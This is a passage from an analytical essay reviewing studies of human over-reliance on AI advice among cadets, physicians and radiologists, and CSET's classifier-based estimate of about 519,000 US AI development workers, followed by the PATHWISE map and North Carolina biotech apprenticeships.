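But some of the advice was right, so not every switch was over-reliance. The participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

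Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

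This is encouraging for the recommendation on qualifications, but people were not randomly assigned to be West Point cadets or civilians. The cadets took the test three years later than the civilians, knew more about AI, and were better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 percent. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but other differences could still explain it.

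They also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concluded that military training had not reduced algorithm aversion. But that figure probably includes many people who were already right and had no reason to switch, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were counted.

### Doctors and language models

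Newer studies examine language models, which give fluent explanations and often cite sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

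Physicians were much more likely to give up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have found a citation convincing because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. Still, it seems risky to rely on a citation that looks relevant instead of checking.

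The study's counts also imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5 percent of the decisions, so the physicians who reviewed its answers did worse than the AI did. They switched from a right answer to its wrong one 17 times, but failed to adopt its correct answer 61 times. The questions were multiple choice and came from public tests, which the model may have seen in training, so the result may not carry over to a clinic. It does show that a person in the loop can also reduce accuracy by trusting the system too little.

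Training does not remove the opposite risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 percent, and those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

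Experience seems to give partial protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

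Researchers in such studies plant far more errors than a good system would make, so the overall harm in ordinary use should be smaller. In a pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and 12 readings met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. That is one harmful adoption for every ten AI errors, close to the rate for the careful operator in the invented example. This result differs so much from the mammogram study's that no single figure for how well humans catch errors would be believable.

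### Tests of remedies

Incentives to pay attention improved people's performance in general, but faulty AI advice still lowered their accuracy, according to *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). The paper tested incentives, among other things, in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose obvious answer is often wrong. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

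Another approach is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in single decisions this "cognitive forcing" has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The physicians in the dermatology study had also recorded their own answers first, and many still abandoned correct ones.

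Explanations can even make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests designing systems so that their answers are easy to check, which is a more specific goal than any in the CSET paper. That goal would be difficult to meet in a case like Patriot's, where the operator had seconds to decide and little to check the radar track against.

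## How many people build AI in the United States, and how were they counted?

The 2022 survey suggested that skilled people matter more to AI projects than compute does. If so, a government that wants a strong AI industry needs to know how many it has. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, published in June 2026, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were building AI systems in March 2026, around 0.3 percent of all employed people. CSET's older definition of the AI workforce would have given nearly 28 million.

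### Why earlier counts were so large

Earlier counts mixed people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose work AI may change. These groups need different policies. A course that teaches office staff to use a chatbot may help them, but it does little to relieve a shortage of people who can train new models.

One common method is to count everyone in certain occupations. In January 2021, CSET did this with 54 occupations from the government's classification whose members worked on AI products or could do so. Those occupations had 14 million workers in 2018, about 9 percent of US employment. In an April 2026 post for CSET, the analyst Luke Koslosky explained that this method can overcount, because it includes whole occupations in which only some people build AI, and can also miss people who build AI in other occupations. It is still useful for measuring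 potential supply, because official statistics on pay, education and location use the same occupations.

The other common method is to look for AI skills in job advertisements. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), a posting counts as an AI job if it mentions at least one skill from a set list, and the definition includes AI ethics and governance. This method picks up new tools quickly, but it also counts jobs that mention AI only in passing.

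### What counts as an AI development job

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita defined an AI development job as one that requires specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. That development includes designing, training and deploying models, and writing the applications and supporting software around them. Experience with PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, is an example of a specialised skill.

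Experts used the following matrix to label postings, especially the unusual ones.

| Does the role directly contribute to developing AI systems? | Needs technical AI skills | May need them | Does not need them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Maybe | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| No | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The matrix is looser than the written definition, which requires a role both to contribute to AI development and to need technical AI skills. The matrix counts any role that clearly contributes to development, even one that needs no technical AI skills, such as the project manager of a team building an AI system. It excludes cloud database administrators because they provide general infrastructure and need no AI expertise.

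### Teaching a computer to read job advertisements

The data came from Lightcast, a company that collects online job postings and workers' profiles. Lightcast had 484.6 million US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. That was too many to read, so the team trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

They started with 56,000 postings. Some were drawn at random from all postings, and the rest at random from those that mentioned AI or machine learning. Without the second sample, they would have found very few AI jobs to learn from. Experts then read 1,023 postings and labelled 230 as AI development jobs. They concentrated on the title and duties, since it's often unclear from a list of skills whether someone will build AI or just use it.

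Next, the team wrote more than 60 labelling rules. Some checked for keywords, such as the phrase "build machine learning pipelines", which suggested an AI development job, or the title "attorney", which suggested otherwise. Others used a small language model to answer a question, and could distinguish a business analyst who helps a data science team develop an AI product from one who builds dashboards and needs only a general understanding of machine learning.

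No rule is reliable alone, and the rules often conflict. A statistical model therefore used the patterns of agreement and conflict among them to give each of 50,000 postings a provisional label. This technique, called weak supervision, uses many rough labels in place of a few careful ones.

Finally, the team trained a logistic regression on the 50,000 postings and ran it on the full dataset. A logistic regression is a simple model that gives each feature of the text a weight and combines the weights into a probability. CSET has published the code, but the postings are under licence.

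### What the count found

The classifier identified 1.6 million AI development postings, about 0.3 percent of the total. In 2025 there were 331,445, or about 0.8 percent of that year's postings. The share fell in 2023, when demand for technical staff in general also dropped, and has risen since 2024. Under CSET's older definition, 80 million postings in the same dataset would have counted, fifty times as many.

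Data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine learning engineers made up nearly 45 percent of the AI development postings. But job titles did not always show whether a job involved AI development. The classifier labeled 94 percent of postings for machine learning engineers as AI development, compared with 74 percent for engineers who work on language processing and 52 percent for data scientists. It rejected one posting for a machine learning engineer because the main duty was to build mapping software from sensor data.

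Other counts of postings in 2025 were higher. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the share of US postings that mentioned AI skills at 2.6 percent, about three times the figure CSET got from Lightcast data. The University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reported 1.13 percent, using advertisements from employers' own career pages. All these figures are much closer to one another than to CSET's old count, which included about one in six postings.

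### From advertisements to workers

A posting is a job that an employer says it wants to fill, so the team needed another step to estimate how many people already do this work. For each occupation, they multiplied the AI development share of postings by the number of people employed, and then added up the results:

AI development workers = sum over all occupations of (AI share of postings × people employed)

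If there were, for example, 200,000 data scientists and 20,000 machine learning engineers, the method would count 52 percent of the first group and 94 percent of the second. That would be 104,000 data scientists and 18,800 machine learning engineers, or 122,800 people in total.

This assumes that the mix of jobs employers advertise matches the mix of jobs people already have. Earlier studies, including the OECD working paper *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, made the same assumption, but Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledged that nobody had tested it directly for AI roles.

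The method assumes that AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs as of job postings, and there is good reason to doubt this in a growing field. If a company with 1,000 data scientists, 100 of whom build AI, advertises 50 AI development jobs and 50 others, the method would estimate that 500 of its data scientists already build AI, five times the true number. Old postings could cause the opposite error. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita do not specify which years' postings they used to calculate the shares. If they used all postings since 2010, the shares may be too low for the workforce of 2026.

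The LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* describes a comparison of 11.5 million expired postings with workers' job changes in 2025. For most of the 22 broad occupational groups, the group's share of postings was within two percentage points of its share of job changes. But computer and mathematical jobs made up 7 percent of postings and only 4 percent of job changes, probably because employers advertise one remote job in many states. Duplicates like these would inflate the 1.6 million figure, but they would affect the 519,000 figure only if employers duplicated AI jobs more often than other jobs in the same occupation.

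Many people also get jobs that nobody advertised. Work Shift, a publication about education and employment, cited research by Steven Davis and colleagues that found workplaces with no vacancies at the end of a month made more than 40 percent of the next month's hires. This may matter most for senior staff. Vice presidents of engineering and data managers were much more prominent in CSET's employment estimate than in its job postings data. The brief suggests employers may want a different workforce from the one they have, but companies also often promote managers from within. If the few manager jobs that are advertised are mostly at AI firms, the method would apply an unusually high AI share to every manager with the same title.

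### How accurate is the classifier?

The team tested the classifier on 108 postings that experts had labelled by hand. Its precision, the share of flagged postings that were AI development jobs, was 86.0 percent. Its recall, the share of AI development jobs that it flagged, was 95.6 percent. Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 90.5 percent.

The brief does not include the counts behind these rates, but only one set of whole numbers fits them. The reconstruction below and the calculations based on it are not CSET's.

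| | Classifier chose AI development | Classifier chose other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chose AI development | 43 | 2 | 45 |
| Experts chose other | 7 | 56 | 63 |

The brief's text correctly gives 45 AI development postings and 63 others, but its results table seems to swap the two numbers. The headline "91.7% F1" is also ambiguous. It could be the classifier's accuracy, since 99 of its 108 answers were right and Koslosky's post called the figure accuracy. It could also be the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size, which rounds to 91.7 percent too. Neither problem changes the estimates.

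The test sample is a more serious problem. The classifier wrongly flagged 7 of the 63 other postings, or 11 percent. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged more than 50 million postings in the full dataset, but it flagged only 1.6 million in total. Its false-positive rate on the full dataset must therefore be below about a third of one percent.

The test postings were not typical of the full dataset. About 42 percent of them were AI development jobs, compared with 0.3 percent of the full dataset by the classifier's count. The pool they came from also had a high proportion of postings that mention AI or machine learning, which are much harder to judge than ads for nurses or truck drivers. The 86 percent precision therefore can't be assumed to apply to the full count.

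Because AI jobs are so rare, even a very small error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,000 non-AI postings, about 240,000 of the 1.6 million it flagged would be mistakes. At one in 1,000, about 480,000 would be, or 30 percent. Experts could estimate the share of mistakes by reading a few hundred of the flagged postings, drawn at random.

The finding that the AI workforce is small is more certain than the exact numbers. If the classifier wrongly counted some jobs as AI development, the true workforce would be even smaller. It would have to miss most AI development jobs for their true share of all postings since 2010 to reach 1 percent. It is reasonable to read the employment estimate as "about half a million", but the figure of 519,000 implies more precision than the estimate has.

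### PATHWISE

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses the results in PATHWISE, a public map of AI and cybersecurity workers that it launched in October 2025. Kinoshita was one of three people who reviewed and tested the map, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Users can choose a state or metropolitan area and see how many AI jobs employers advertised there, the estimated number of AI workers, the most common occupations, and the colleges that produce the most graduates in related fields. They can also separate federal jobs from private ones. Until June 2026, the map used the older occupation-based definition.

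PATHWISE counts job postings in each area directly, but for employment, the Emerging Technology Observatory multiplies the number of local workers in each occupation by a national AI share. A thousand data scientists in San Francisco and a thousand in Omaha would therefore add the same number of AI workers to the map, even if far more of those in San Francisco built AI. The employment figures show where the relevant occupations are concentrated, but not where people in those occupations are most likely to work on AI.

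The education figures are broader still. The map counts graduates in six fields, including computer science, general mathematics and business administration, because employers asked for these degrees most often in AI job postings. Most people with a business degree will never build an AI system, and a college may rank near the top of PATHWISE's list simply because it has a large business school.

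### Apprenticeships in North Carolina

Kinoshita has also studied how to train workers for biotechnology manufacturing, which is short of them. In *Biotech Manufacturing Apprenticeships*, Koslosky, Batalis and Kinoshita (2025) examined the North Carolina Life Sciences Apprenticeship Consortium, a group of drug and biotechnology companies that recruit and train technicians together. The technicians run equipment, test samples and follow strict safety procedures, and they need technical training but not a four-year degree.

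Apprentices earn a wage while they learn on the job and take classes. Each company registers its own programme with the state, but the consortium shares an administrator, standard documents and recruitment, which works because the companies want similar basic skills. Before starting, apprentices take BioWork, a community college certificate that employers in the state already recognise. The organisers trained more people than there were apprenticeships because some would discover that they disliked working in protective equipment, and others could go straight into an entry-level job.

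The study is based on seven interviews, six with people who had helped to develop the programme and one with a former apprentice from a different, company-run scheme. The team conducted them before the consortium had recruited any apprentices, so the study is a useful account of how to set up such a programme but can't show whether this one works.

By spring 2025 the consortium had awarded more than 254 BioWork scholarships, and seven member companies had hired 38 apprentices, according to NCBiotech's *Focus on National Apprenticeship Day* (2025). NCBiotech, a non-profit funded mainly by the state, leads the wider coalition behind the programme. The apprentice count excludes scholarship holders who took ordinary jobs in the industry, so it understates the benefit of the training. But without a comparison group, it is unclear how many trainees would have found such jobs anyway.

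Koslosky and colleagues advised other organisers to check that a shortage exists and that an apprenticeship suits the job, and to involve employers from the start. Companies also need someone with enough authority and time to run the scheme, or an overstretched recruitment department may neglect it.

Pay was another difficulty, and the former apprentice had left her programme early because she could earn more doing the same work as a regular employee. Her managers still considered the apprenticeship a success because they had gained a trained worker. At CSL Seqirus, a consortium member, apprentices can apply for permanent jobs after six months and finish their training in the new post, which may avoid this problem. The members have also agreed not to poach one another's staff. This protects their investment in training, but could hold down wages if it makes better offers harder to get.

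CSET's *Policy Takeaways for Biotech Manufacturing Apprenticeships* recommends that policymakers steadily fund community colleges and organisations that bring employers and trainers together, and reach out to people who have never heard of the industry. It also calls for money to cover stipends, mentoring and child care, and for regular regional studies of what kinds of workers employers lack. North Carolina's organisers had such a study before they began, and it showed that demand for workers would probably outgrow supply. The AI brief does not yet offer an equivalent because it counts advertised jobs and estimates the number of workers, but does not measure how many vacancies employers fail to fill.
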